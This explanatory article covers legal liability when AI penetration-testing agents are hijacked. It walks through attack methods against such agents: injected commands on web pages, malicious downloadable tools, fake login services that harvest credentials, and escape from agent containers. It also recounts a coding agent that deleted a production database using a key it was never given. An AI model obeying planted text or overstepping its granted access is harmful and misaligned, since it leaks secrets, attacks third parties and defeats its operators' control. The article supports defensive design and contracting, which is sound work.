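# Who is liable when an AI security testing agent is hijacked and causes damage

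## What is an AI security agent, and who can be harmed when one is hijacked?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, made to find weaknesses before criminals do. Companies have long bought these tests from specialist firms. An AI security agent is software built on a language model that plans and carries out such a test with little or no human direction. By 2026 these agents had become ordinary products. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, put one on general sale on 31 March that year, advertising round-the-clock testing for much less than a manual test costs (AWS, 2026).

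An AI security agent has to read whatever the target system sends back, and other people write some of that text. An outsider who plants instructions in it can take control of the agent and use it to harm the company under test, the people running the agent, or uninvolved third parties. The outsider is the obvious person to bear the loss but may never be found, which leaves the organisations that ordered the test, ran it, or built the software.

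### From signed permission to final report

A penetration test without permission is a break-in, so testers first get permission in writing. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before anyone touches a system, the testers and the organisation's managers agree on rules and goals and sign a plan. The plan sets the scope, meaning the systems the test may touch and the methods it may use. It lists the addresses of permitted machines and of those that are off limits, such as a payroll database too important to risk. It also sets out forbidden actions and what everyone must do if something goes wrong. If another company hosts part of the network, that company usually has to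 consent in writing as well.

In the discovery phase, the testers collect machine names, addresses and software versions, and compare them with databases of known weaknesses. Then they attack, because a working exploit confirms a weakness that a scan can only suggest. The first success often gives only partial access, so the testers may install more tools on that machine and start discovery again from there. Much of a test's value comes from this repetition, since small weaknesses can combine into a serious one, but it also means that nobody knows at the start exactly where the test will lead. The testers keep logs and write progress reports throughout, and finish with a document that describes each weakness, rates its severity and recommends a fix.

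Scarfone and colleagues warn that a security test can damage systems or put them out of action, and that experienced human testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Who should bear the risk was therefore an open question before AI agents existed, and official advice conflicts. Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to ask outside testers to assume some of it, and note that the testers may be held responsible for damage to the organisation. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* gives teams building public services nearly the opposite advice: their agreement should confirm that the testing firm is not liable for disruption and will stop work at once if it causes any.

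### What changes when an agent does the work

Software has automated parts of this process for many years, but a human analyst made the judgements. Early systems built on language models suggested next steps and left the decisions to a person. More recent systems carry out reconnaissance, exploitation and the steps after a successful break-in themselves, according to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026).

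Engineers at AWS say their agent begins a run by finding the sign-in page and logging in with details the customer has supplied. Scanners then map the application. Specialised worker agents, with tools that include code execution, go through a fixed list of tasks for each type of weakness. The system then creates its own tasks from what it has found so far and adapts them to the application's responses. Other components try to reproduce each finding, score its severity and write the report. Most runs finish within 16 hours.

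The first concern for liability is the agent's login credentials, which it can leak or misuse. AWS encourages customers to create new accounts with narrow permissions for the agent, but customers in a hurry may not do so. George Gerchow, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), calls a testing agent "the most overprivileged insider you have".

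The agent also acts on what it reads. T Y and Nath (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that the usual safeguards on language models assume a supervising human, trusted input and text-only output. But a security agent takes input from systems that an adversary may control, and its output goes straight into commands and attack tools. Some designs keep human supervision. In PentestGPT, one of the systems in their survey, a person checks each action before it runs.

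Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, offer a way to measure how far a system is an agent at all. Let P be the sequence of actions that it takes in a run, and O the sequence of things that it observes. Their measure is

α = I(P; O) / H(P),

where H(P) is the uncertainty about the actions and I(P; O) is the part of that uncertainty which the observations explain. A program that always runs the same three scanners in the same order scores 0, however sophisticated the model inside it. A system whose every step follows from what it has seen scores 1. Noumi and colleagues mean this as a measure of autonomy, but it says something about exposure too. The higher the score, the more room there is for whoever writes the observations to influence the actions. A high score does not make hijacking inevitable, because separate software can still block a forbidden step. Noumi and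 colleagues argue that scope limits have to sit in such software, since a limit that exists only as an instruction to the model fails just when hostile text is arguing against it.

Using an AI agent also changes what the client agrees to. A signed plan traditionally describes the type of testing, the approach and the tools. AWS customers can't preview what its agent will do, because the plan develops as the agent explores, but they can exclude addresses beforehand, watch the logs and stop the run. The client is consenting to a boundary more than to a course of action, so it matters a good deal whether the agent stays within that boundary. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) observes that evaluations measure almost entirely whether an agent can break in, and hardly ever whether it stayed within scope or whether anyone can audit what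 it did. Dos Santos also ran some of the paper's own acceptance tests and found a real gap in enforcement.

### The parties

The client is the organisation whose systems are being tested. The operator is whoever runs the agent, either a testing firm or the client's own staff. The maker is the company or project that built the agent, and the model provider is the company whose language model it runs on. A third party is anyone harmed who did not sign the testing contract, such as a supplier that shares a network with the client. The hijacker is the outsider who takes control of the agent.

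One organisation often fills two of these roles. A testing firm that writes its own agent is both operator and maker. A retailer that uses the AWS agent to test its own website is both client and operator, and AWS is the maker. AWS makes such customers responsible for having authority to test every system that the test may affect. It also requires them to prove they own the target by adding a code to the site or its domain records, and it blocks requests to other addresses. IANS reports that the researcher Richard Fan got the agent to test websites outside his control despite the ownership check.

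Free tools divide the roles differently. Keygraph's *Shannon* is an agent for testing web applications, with an open-source edition that Keygraph describes as "free to run yourself". The operator installs it, gives it the application's source code and any login details the test needs, and supplies a key to a model provider's service (Keygraph recommends Anthropic's). The maker earns no fee and need not know that the test is happening, while the model provider deals directly with the operator. A client that runs such a tool on its own systems has no testing contract, so if the agent harms a supplier, there is no outside testing firm to blame or to share the cost.

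### Hijacking, straying and misconfiguration

An agent can do damage in ways that look alike from the outside and that the law may nonetheless treat differently.

An agent is hijacked when an outsider gets it to act for the outsider's ends. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it and treat it as an instruction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that this works because current agents generally receive trusted instructions and outside data as a single input. For example, an outsider might put a comment on the client's website that instructs any automated tester to send its login details to a certain address, and the agent sends them. An outsider can also hijack an agent without giving it an order, by planting false information such as a forged record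 that lists a stranger's server as the client's.

An agent strays when it exceeds its permitted targets or actions without an outsider causing it to, for example by following a link from the client's shop to a payment company's login page and attacking that page. Fan saw a milder case in the AWS agent, which, according to IANS, occasionally used more aggressive techniques than it needed to find out whether a weakness existed. This counts as straying in method because AWS instructs the agent to prove a weakness with as little impact as possible, for instance by reading a database's version number instead of deleting a table. NIST separates hijacking from straying in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which lists attacks through hostile data separately from harm done by models that nobody has compromised.

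Misconfiguration is a human mistake in setting up the test. For example, if an operator types one wrong digit into an address range, the agent can attack someone else's server while following its instructions exactly. In guidance that predates these agents, Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to confirm, before they begin, that every public address on the list belongs to the client, and suggest checking the public registers.

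The distinction affects whom a claimant can plausibly blame. If the agent was hijacked, the operator will probably argue that the criminal who hijacked it caused the damage. If the agent strayed, no criminal was involved, and attention turns to how the maker designed the agent and how closely the operator watched it. If the damage came from a wrong digit, the claimant can blame whoever typed it.

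A real incident may involve more than one of these failures. If an operator gives an agent far too much access and someone hijacks it, the operator has contributed to a loss that the hijacker started. Proving which failure occurred could also be hard. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the time, tool and commands of every test, partly so that testers can answer accusations. That record may not be enough for an agent, because it shows which commands the agent ran but not which text prompted them. Repeating the test may not settle the question either, because results can vary between runs, as AWS acknowledges.

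### Routes to liability

The first place to look is the contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it. The client and the testing firm can use it to decide in advance who pays. They can include a liability cap, which limits how much one party can make the other pay, or an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, including claims that others bring. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises in *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) that the contract and the insurance policies should expressly cover liability for the AI's autonomous actions. This warning is more telling because the article otherwise mostly argues for buying such tests.

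Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm to someone who was owed that care. It requires no contract, so it is the natural claim for a third party. The claimant must prove the carelessness and that it caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind the law compensates. This last requirement is a problem in computer cases because the economic loss rule, a US doctrine, often bars negligence and product claims for purely financial loss. English courts are similarly reluctant to allow such claims.

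Under strict product liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In principle, the maker is then liable even if it took care. These rules may not apply to a security agent, because legal systems differ on whether software is a product. The rules were also developed for injuries and property damage, so they may not cover other losses.

Criminal law is mainly concerned with punishing offenders, and only incidentally with compensating victims. Under the main statutes, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, liability depends on whether access was unauthorised and on the accused's state of mind. These tests are easy to apply to a hijacker, but much harder to apply to an operator whose agent entered a stranger's system against the operator's wishes. The US statute also allows some victims to sue for their losses,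 so it can matter even when prosecutors don't bring a case.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, to give all of these rules the same facts to work on.

A retailer pays a testing firm $40,000 for a penetration test of its website, including its support forum. The firm uses a security agent that it bought from a separate maker and that runs on another company's language model. Before the test, a stranger posted text on the forum that was written for an AI system to read. The agent reads the post, acts on it, and leaks the retailer's credentials and the testing firm's cloud keys, which are secret codes that let the firm's software use rented computing. The hijacker then uses the agent to attack one of the retailer's suppliers, whose systems are outside the test's scope and who did not know about the test.

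| Party | Role | Signed the testing contract? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Client | Yes | $1,500,000 |
| Testing firm | Operator | Yes | $200,000 |
| Supplier | Third party | No | $600,000 |
| Total | | | $2,300,000 |

The losses are bills and lost trade, with no injuries or broken equipment. Nobody ever finds the hijacker. The contract caps the firm's liability at its $40,000 fee, so if the cap holds, the retailer can recover less than 3% of its losses from the firm. The supplier never agreed to the cap, but no party to the testing contract promised the supplier anything. The facts do not show how narrowly the firm had limited the agent's access or what the maker had told the firm about prompt injection.

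## How are security agents hijacked, and what damage has been shown?

A language model produces its output from one long sequence of text. In a security agent, the sequence starts with the maker's instructions and the operator's description of the job. As the agent works, the software adds whatever each tool returns, such as web pages, error messages and file contents. The software may then run the model's next output as a command. Anyone who controls a page on the target therefore writes some of the text the model uses to produce that command.

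Labels in the sequence show which parts came from the operator and which from a tool, but the labels are just more text. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, trace the weakness to attention, the calculation by which a model relates the pieces of its input to one another:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the text. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each piece of text is to each other piece, and dividing by √d_k keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into weights that set how much each piece's content (held in V) contributes to the result. The formula has no term for whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning infer that hostile text can influence the model as strongly as genuine instructions. This is probably too strong in general, because training can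 make a model much less likely to obey text from a tool. But training does not strictly separate the two kinds of text, so the model may still obey hostile text.

Security agents are also vulnerable because of the job they do. An email assistant has little reason to decode a scrambled string on a web page, but a security agent is expected to investigate one on its target because it may be evidence of a weakness. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suggest that models have also learned from security manuals, in which finding a weakness normally leads to running a command that exploits it. A planted instruction can therefore look like the next step of the test. The operator has also told the model that attacking is authorised, which removes a reason to refuse.

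Attackers can also hijack agents by routes other than web pages. In their September 2026 survey, T Y and Nath separate weaknesses that an agent inherits from its model, such as poisoned training data, from those that appear only when a maker builds an agent around the model. The second group includes false entries in the agent's long-term memory, messages between cooperating agents, and the agent's tools. Memory matters for tracing blame because text an agent stored during one client's test could in principle affect a later test for another client.

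### The CAI experiments

Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which makes Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework for building security agents. Rynning, of Oracle, discovered the weakness and reported it. A company has little to gain from inventing successful attacks on its own product, so the attack results are fairly credible, but the company's results for its own defence need more caution.

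In the main demonstration, the researchers pointed a CAI agent at a web server they controlled. The agent first made a routine request and got an unremarkable answer. It then fetched the whole page, which contained a vulnerability notice styled as a system message. The notice included an encoded command. CAI had wrapped the page in a label telling the model to treat it as data, but the agent still acted on the notice. Less than 20 seconds after first contacting the server, it had reported finding a vulnerability, decoded the command, and prepared to run it. The command would have given the server's owner remote control of the machine running the agent.

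The researchers intercepted that last command, so nobody took over a machine. In another variant, the agent did leak its settings, including a secret key, to the researchers' server, although only within the lab.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 attack variants ten times each. Their introduction reports a 100% success rate, meaning that every variant worked at least once. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded, taking 20.1 seconds on average. Success rates ranged from 70% for instructions hidden in comments to 100% for the most direct approach.

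They then built a defence with four layers:

1. The agent works inside a container, a walled-off environment that keeps its commands away from the rest of the computer.
2. A filter checks web responses for signs of injection before the model receives them, and labels the rest as data.
3. Another filter stops the agent from saving scripts that contain hidden commands.
4. Further checks, some of which use a second AI model, examine what goes into the agent and what comes out.

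With the defence on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the delay averaged about 12 milliseconds. However, the researchers already knew these attacks when they designed the defence. One of the filters looks for a phrase that occurs in their test pages, which a real attacker could avoid by wording the page differently. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the defence fragile and expect new model abilities to create ways around it.

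### Later tests of open-source agents

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, tested 12 popular open-source security agents with seven language models. They switched on every optional protection and gave the attacker control of the target but no knowledge of the operator or the agent. The attacker could reach the operator's own machine through 10 of the 12 agents, including CAI. CAI's perfect score against known attacks in the 2025 experiments therefore did not carry over to a new attack, although the two studies may have tested different releases.

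The new attack needed no injected instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would find none. It worked almost every time, even with models then among the strongest available. *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, by Pasquini and Bazyli, gives an example against an agent called PentAGI. The target's website offers a small program that looks like a decoding tool. The agent downloads it, inspects the code, finds sensible function names and a plausible purpose, and runs it. Disguised code in the program then connects back to the attacker.

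How far the attacker gets after the hijack depends on how the maker built the agent. Most of these systems have a worker, which runs commands, and an orchestrator, which holds the memory, the secret keys and the planning software. The attacker begins in the worker. If the maker has separated the two badly, the attacker can move to the orchestrator, take the keys, alter the software so that control survives a restart, and then break out of the container onto the operator's computer. Three of the 12 agents had no container, so an attacker who hijacked the worker was already on the operator's computer.

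A person approving each command might have interrupted some of these attacks. PentestGPT's earlier design had such a check, but the version Pasquini and colleagues tested ran without one.

### Credentials sent to a false login service

At the TROOPERS security conference on 25 June 2026, Markus Vervier described a way to take an agent's credentials that also involves no instruction. He runs the firm Persistent Security and develops tools for breaking AI defences, according to his speaker page, *Markus Vervier*.

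The attack depends on single sign-on. Many websites redirect visitors to a separate login service, often at another company's address, which confirms who they are and sends them back. An agent has to follow these redirects to test anything behind the login page. But if it is allowed to send its credentials to an outside address, it needs a way to tell a real login service from a fake one.

Vervier (2026), in *Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters*, imagines a company that keeps its code in a public repository and has an agent test each new release. An outsider posts a comment in the repository about trouble with the company's login service and includes an address that the outsider controls. The agent finds the comment while gathering information and tries its credentials at that address. The false service returns believable errors, such as an expired password, which prompt the agent to try other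 credentials. In the demonstration described in TROOPERS's *Counteroffensive AI*, the talk's official abstract, the agent uses test credentials, and the service collects a password, then an application's secret, then a one-time security code. Vervier does not name the product or give a success rate, so the talk shows that the method can work but not how often.

Vervier says this is not prompt injection, because the comment contains no instruction. The planted false information still hijacks the agent, however. The distinction could matter in a dispute over whether a maker's "prompt injection protection" covered the loss.

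Vervier also argues that the usual fixes fail. A fixed list of approved login services fails for companies that run their own, checking where a redirect came from does not work for undocumented services, and asking a person to confirm each login gives up the autonomy the customer paid for. These objections are strongest for an agent that must handle any website unaided. In a single test, the client normally knows which login services it uses and could list them beforehand. Vervier allows for this in the abstract, writing that better prompts will not help "unless you know in advance what the target will look like".

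Vervier lists five things an outsider can do to a security agent. The last column of the table is an inference from how tests are usually set up, because Vervier does not say which party bears each loss.

| Kind of harm | What happens | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The outsider works out that an AI agent is running the test | The operator, slightly; this mainly prepares the other four |
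| Misdirection | The agent spends its effort in a false environment | The operator, who pays for wasted model use, and the client, whose real systems go untested |
| Exfiltration | The agent sends out credentials or other secrets | The client or the operator, depending on whose secrets they are |
| Proxy attack | The agent attacks someone else's systems and so hides the outsider | A third party, and the operator if the attack appears to come from its machines |
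| Self-attack | The agent attacks its own controls or internal services that the outsider cannot reach | The operator, the maker if it hosts the agent, or the client if the agent runs inside its network |

The retailer's case in the previous section combines exfiltration with a proxy attack. Identifying an AI agent can be easy. Vervier suggests hiding a web address in Morse code in a page's comments, because a model decodes it at once, while a person needs time. Some defenders now plant similar material to catch attackers' agents.

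### How often injection succeeds

The best recent figures are for agents in general. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The models acted as office assistants, coding agents and agents operating a computer screen. Each attacker could write one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning the action in its final answer. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged by model from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

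These rates are far below the 91.4% for CAI, but the two are hard to compare. The competition required attackers to conceal their attacks and used agents without instructions to find and exploit weaknesses. But its attackers could see the conversation before writing, which most real attackers could not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The results do not establish the rate for security agents, and no comparable competition for those agents appears to exist.

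A low rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk, because planting text is cheap. If each planted text succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n texts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.5%, a hundred texts would give the outsider a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each on a 2024 model, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain, but some of the five tasks were much harder to induce than others.

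CAISI also found that testing with old attacks can understate the risk of hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked on that model 11% of the time, while new attacks designed for the model worked 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the same problem applies to anyone relying on a maker's test results, because a low attack success rate may mean only that the testers used attacks the maker already knew about.

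### Flaws in named products

Some of the published weaknesses in security agents are ordinary programming mistakes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67511* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw in CAI. The software cleaned the password before using it to log in to another machine, but not the username or the address. OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how an attacker can exploit this by leaving fake login details on the target. When the agent uses them, the attacker's commands run on the operator's computer. No fix existed when INCIBE published its notice in December 2025. The following month, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25130* (2026) recorded another CAI flaw with a similar effect.

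Commercial products have also had vulnerabilities. The newsletter tl;dr sec notes that Richard Fan found five in the AWS agent, one of which AWS had not yet fixed when Fan wrote about the others. Besides bypassing the ownership check, Fan ran commands inside the agent's environment and noticed that the agent copied users' passwords into its findings without masking them, IANS reports. Fan was acting as the customer, so the ownership bypass is closer to deliberate misuse than to hijacking. Amazon disclosed in a September security bulletin, *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026), that a missing check in a plugin for the agent might let outsiders obtain a customer's source code and any credentials stored with it. An outsider would not need to influence the model to do this.

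As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a security agent being hijacked during a paid test. The evidence comes from laboratories, demonstrations and vulnerability notices. The lack of public cases is only weak reassurance, because testing firms and clients have good reasons to keep such an incident quiet, and an operator might not notice that a login attempt had gone to a fake service.

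### PocketOS

The best-known real loss of 2026 involved a coding agent that had not been hijacked. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, its founder Jer Crane was using the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, in a test version of the software. The agent had a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting some stored data. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send the hosting company, Railway, a single command that erased the live database in nine seconds. Rental companies lost bookings, and some could not find the records of customers who were arriving to collect cars.

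Crane said that PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed and broken its rules. That statement is poor evidence of why it acted, because a model asked to explain itself generates a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, adds two causes outside the agent. First, the key gave access to everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create keys that were too powerful. Second, Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so customers could undo them, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to such commands.

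PocketOS is a case of straying. The incident harmed the agent's own user first and then that user's customers, and Crane said the company had contacted lawyers. The case is useful here mainly because it shows that an agent with a powerful key and no enforced limits can destroy a database by mistake, with no attacker involved. A hijacker who reached the same agent could have done so on purpose. Limiting what the key could do or delaying the deletion would have reduced the loss in either case.

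### Knowledge, control and the lack of a full fix

The general risk of hijacking was public well before these products became common. Dziemian and colleagues trace the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection to papers from 2022 and 2023. CAISI published its explanation of agent hijacking in January 2025, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning showed the problem in a security agent later that year. AWS did not put its agent on general sale until March 2026. An operator or maker will therefore find it hard to argue now that a hijacking was unforeseeable, though a particular flaw may still have been unknown.

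Several parties could have prevented or reduced the harm in the attacks described above. The model provider can train the model to resist planted text. The maker decides whether the worker can reach secret keys and whether separate software blocks forbidden addresses. The operator chooses the product, the machine it runs on and how closely anyone watches it. The client often controls which accounts the agent receives and is best placed to know which login services are real.

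Human approval does not settle who was responsible, either, because a person can hardly agree to instructions they cannot see. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examines a commercial assistant that fixed software bugs after a developer tagged them. The assistant's makers told the researchers that a user who tagged a bug was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The researchers ran their own code on the assistant's host by hiding instructions in the bug report that did not show on the page the developer saw.

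There is no complete fix. Programmers can repair a missing check in a login function, but the four-layer CAI defence only detects and blocks attacks, leaving the underlying weakness in place. Pasquini and colleagues advise makers to assume that the model will act maliciously and to design the rest of the system to limit the damage it can do. Their results suggest that this partly works. They found no reliable way to reach the operator's machine through two of the 12 agents, Artemis and Strix, and Strix also protected its secret keys. But an attacker could still use either agent to attack other people's systems.

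## What do penetration testing contracts say about who pays?

No technical measure rules out hijacking, so a client that suffers one will soon turn to the contract it signed before the test. This usually consists of several documents. A contract with the British testing firm Pentest Limited, for example, is made up of the firm's *Terms & Conditions*, a proposal, an authorisation form and a form accepting the proposal. The clauses in such contracts are mostly written for mistakes by the tester. They are harder to apply to a hijacked agent, because a stranger is using the tester's tools and permissions.

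Two contracts may matter. A client that hires a testing firm signs a contract with that firm, and whoever runs a commercial agent accepts the seller's standard terms. A client that runs the agent itself has only the seller's terms. In the invented case, the retailer has a contract with the testing firm, and the firm has another with the agent's maker.

### Permission, scope and rules of engagement

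The authorisation form records the client's permission. The *Penetration Testing Supplemental Terms and Conditions* (2022) of Armor, a security company, require customers to complete one. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest a one- or two-page memo that testers can show to the client's staff, listing the systems and activities the client has allowed. Permission matters most in criminal law. In a dispute about money, it stops the client from complaining about an intrusion it asked for. But the retailer's permission to log in to its website and attack it did not cover sending the login details to a stranger, and the retailer had no power to permit an attack on its supplier.

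*Pre-engagement Interactions*, a guide for testers from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, distinguishes the scope, which sets what the testers may test, from the rules of engagement, which set how they may test it. A hijacked agent that attacks the supplier has left the scope. Whether the testing firm has broken its contract depends on what it promised. A firm that promised the agent would touch only the listed systems is in breach as soon as the agent touches another, however careful the firm was. If the firm promised only reasonable care and skill, the client has to prove carelessness. English law implies this weaker promise into most contracts for services. The stronger promise is valuable to a client worried about hijacking, although a liability cap would still limit what the client could collect.

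The rules of engagement should also settle when testing stops. Scarfone and colleagues write in their template that "criteria for halting the information security testing should be provided", along with a plan for what testers do if an adversary attacks during the test. They were thinking of testers who find an intruder in the client's network. In a hijacking, the intruder controls the tester, so the agent can't be relied on to report it. A suitable clause would let either side stop the agent and cancel its credentials at once, and forbid a restart until someone had worked out what the agent had read.

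They recommend listing the addresses from which the test will come, and say that administrators can set security alarms to ignore activity from those addresses where this suits the test. This becomes risky with AI agents, because a hijacker who controls the agent would be attacking from an address that the client's alarms ignore. If the testing firm asked for that setting, it and the client are likely to argue about who should pay for harm caused by the delay in noticing the attack.

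XBOW, which sells AI penetration testing, proposes more specific rules in *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing*. It advises buyers to list the actions an agent may take alone and those that need human approval, such as moving from one machine to another or opening sensitive data. This list would help a client after a hijacking, because an agent that skipped a required approval has broken the agreed rules, no matter who was controlling it. The client may then not need to prove that the hijacking was anyone's fault.

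### The client's promises

Testing firms and sellers usually make the client promise that it has the right to authorise the test. That promise is harder to make when other companies host parts of the client's systems. The security firm Sophos requires customers to make sure that testing is "permitted under all applicable third-party Terms of Service", and it disclaims responsibility for any effect on the testing if they don't. Some hosts give permission in advance. AWS, according to its *Penetration Testing* page, allows customers to test certain services under its own policy.

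Sellers of agents go further, because the customer chooses the targets. Under Horizon3.ai's *Terms of Service and License Agreement* (2026) for its automated testing product NodeZero, the customer defines the scope and is "solely responsible" for ensuring that external tests are properly authorised. That promise covers the targets the customer picked. If a hijacker sends the agent to a supplier the customer never listed, the customer has a good argument that it kept its promise. Its position is weaker if the text that hijacked the agent was planted on a hosted forum whose owner had never agreed to the test, because the agent should not have been reading that forum.

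Clients also accept warnings that tests can cause disruption. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit that sells tests, has customers acknowledge "an element of risk" in its terms, especially for live systems. AWS warns that its agent may have unintended effects despite safeguards, and recommends running it only on a pre-production copy of the application. Strike's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), which cover a service that combines AI agents with human testers, make the client responsible for keeping adequate backups, having appropriate insurance and warning Strike about critical systems.

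A duty to back up data is reasonable where an agent might delete it, as the coding agent did at PocketOS. It helps little after a leak, because restoring a database does not make a stolen password secret again. The parties could also dispute which risks the client accepted. Strike warns of "temporary disruption, performance degradation, or unintended effects". A firm would probably call a leak of credentials an unintended effect, and the client would reply that it accepted the ordinary hazards of testing, but not the handover of its passwords to a criminal.

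Ethiack, another testing company, promises that its services will not damage the client's systems or create new vulnerabilities in them, but then "assumes no liability for security breaches" or for damage to those systems. A court would have to decide how far, if at all, the client could rely on the promise.

### Caps, exclusions and indemnities

Besides caps and indemnities, most of these contracts contain exclusions, which rule out liability for certain types of loss, however small. The exclusions apply first, and only the client's remaining loss counts towards the cap.

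Contracts often exclude liability for indirect or consequential loss. English law's distinction between direct and indirect loss goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). Direct loss follows naturally from the breach, while indirect loss arises from special circumstances that the parties knew about when they made the contract. Lost profit can be either. If a hijacked agent takes a shop's website offline, the lost sales follow quite naturally, so an exclusion of only "indirect loss" might not cover them. Sellers usually exclude lost profits by name to avoid this argument.

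The table compares the standard terms of three sellers of AI testing. The AWS column comes from the company's general Customer Agreement (2026), which applies to its services unless more specific terms override it. The last column comes from XBOW's *Terms and Conditions*.

| | AWS | Horizon3.ai | XBOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for use of the service | Customer, unless AWS's own breach caused the problem | Customer | Customer |
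| Cap on the seller's liability | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Losses excluded by name | Lost profits and revenue, value of the customer's data | Lost profits and revenue, lost data, security breaches | Lost profits, lost data |
| Outside claims the seller will cover | Intellectual property | US intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outside claims the customer must cover | Any claim about its use of the service | Includes claims related to probing its own systems | Includes claims about unauthorised use |
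| Stated exception for gross negligence | No | Yes | No |

Horizon3.ai's exclusion of any "breach of data or system security" is the most damaging for the victim of a hijacking, because a hijacking is such a breach. AWS bases its cap on what the customer spends on the service that caused the loss, so a customer that spends millions a year on AWS computing but a few thousand dollars on the security agent could recover at most a few thousand dollars for damage the agent causes. pentest-ai's *Terms of Service* (2026), published as a draft awaiting legal review, would cap liability at $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, which is $468 for a customer on the $39 monthly plan.

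The indemnities favor the sellers. All three sellers promise to defend customers against claims that the software infringes someone's intellectual property, but none promises to cover a third party whose systems the agent attacks. Customers make broader promises, which the liability cap generally doesn't limit. AWS customers, for example, must cover third-party claims about their use of the service, including "any activities under your AWS account". If a hijacked agent attacked a supplier and the supplier sued AWS, AWS would have a strong basis for making the customer pay.

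Horizon3.ai's indemnity is less clear. Customers must cover claims "related to" probing or intruding into their own systems, including those hosted by others. An attack on the supplier is an intrusion into someone else's systems, so the indemnity may not cover it. Horizon3.ai could argue that the attack was related to the test because the agent met the hostile text while probing the customer's systems. But many US courts want clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence, which would help the customer if Horizon3.ai had built the agent badly.

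Under XBOW's terms, a client whose passwords the agent leaked could argue that its indirect losses are neither excluded nor capped. The terms exclude lost profits and indirect loss except when a party breaches confidentiality, and the cap applies only to "direct damages". XBOW would probably reply that a criminal took the passwords, and that it had promised only commercially reasonable efforts to keep customer data secure.

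### Who accepts responsibility for what the agent decides

In these terms, none of the three sellers accepts general responsibility for the agent's autonomous acts. They mostly address the question indirectly, by making the customer responsible for "use" or "activities" without specifying whether a person must have chosen them.

The AWS wording comes closest to describing a hijacking. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including activity they didn't authorise and activity by third parties, which includes hijackers. The exception is activity that AWS caused by breaching the agreement, so the customer has to identify a promise that AWS broke. The most likely candidate is its promise to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. That might help a customer who lost source code through a flaw like the missing check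 that Amazon disclosed in September, but it would help much less if the agent worked as designed and an attacker hijacked it with a planted message.

XBOW's contract makes the customer responsible for use of the service through the customer's systems "with or without Customer's knowledge or consent". Applying this clause to a hijacker who plants text on the customer's website for the agent to find seems strained. The clause sits among provisions about accounts and passwords, and the hijacker isn't obviously using the service. XBOW could still argue that the hijacker is using it indirectly through the customer's systems.

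XBOW's terms also excuse either side when something beyond its reasonable control prevents it from meeting its obligations. The examples include "sabotage" and "denial of service attacks or similar attacks", and a hijacking could count as sabotage. But it is hard to call an event beyond a seller's control if the seller should have prepared for it. The client could point out that XBOW's product is meant to be aimed at hostile or compromised systems, and that makers can limit what a hijacked agent can do.

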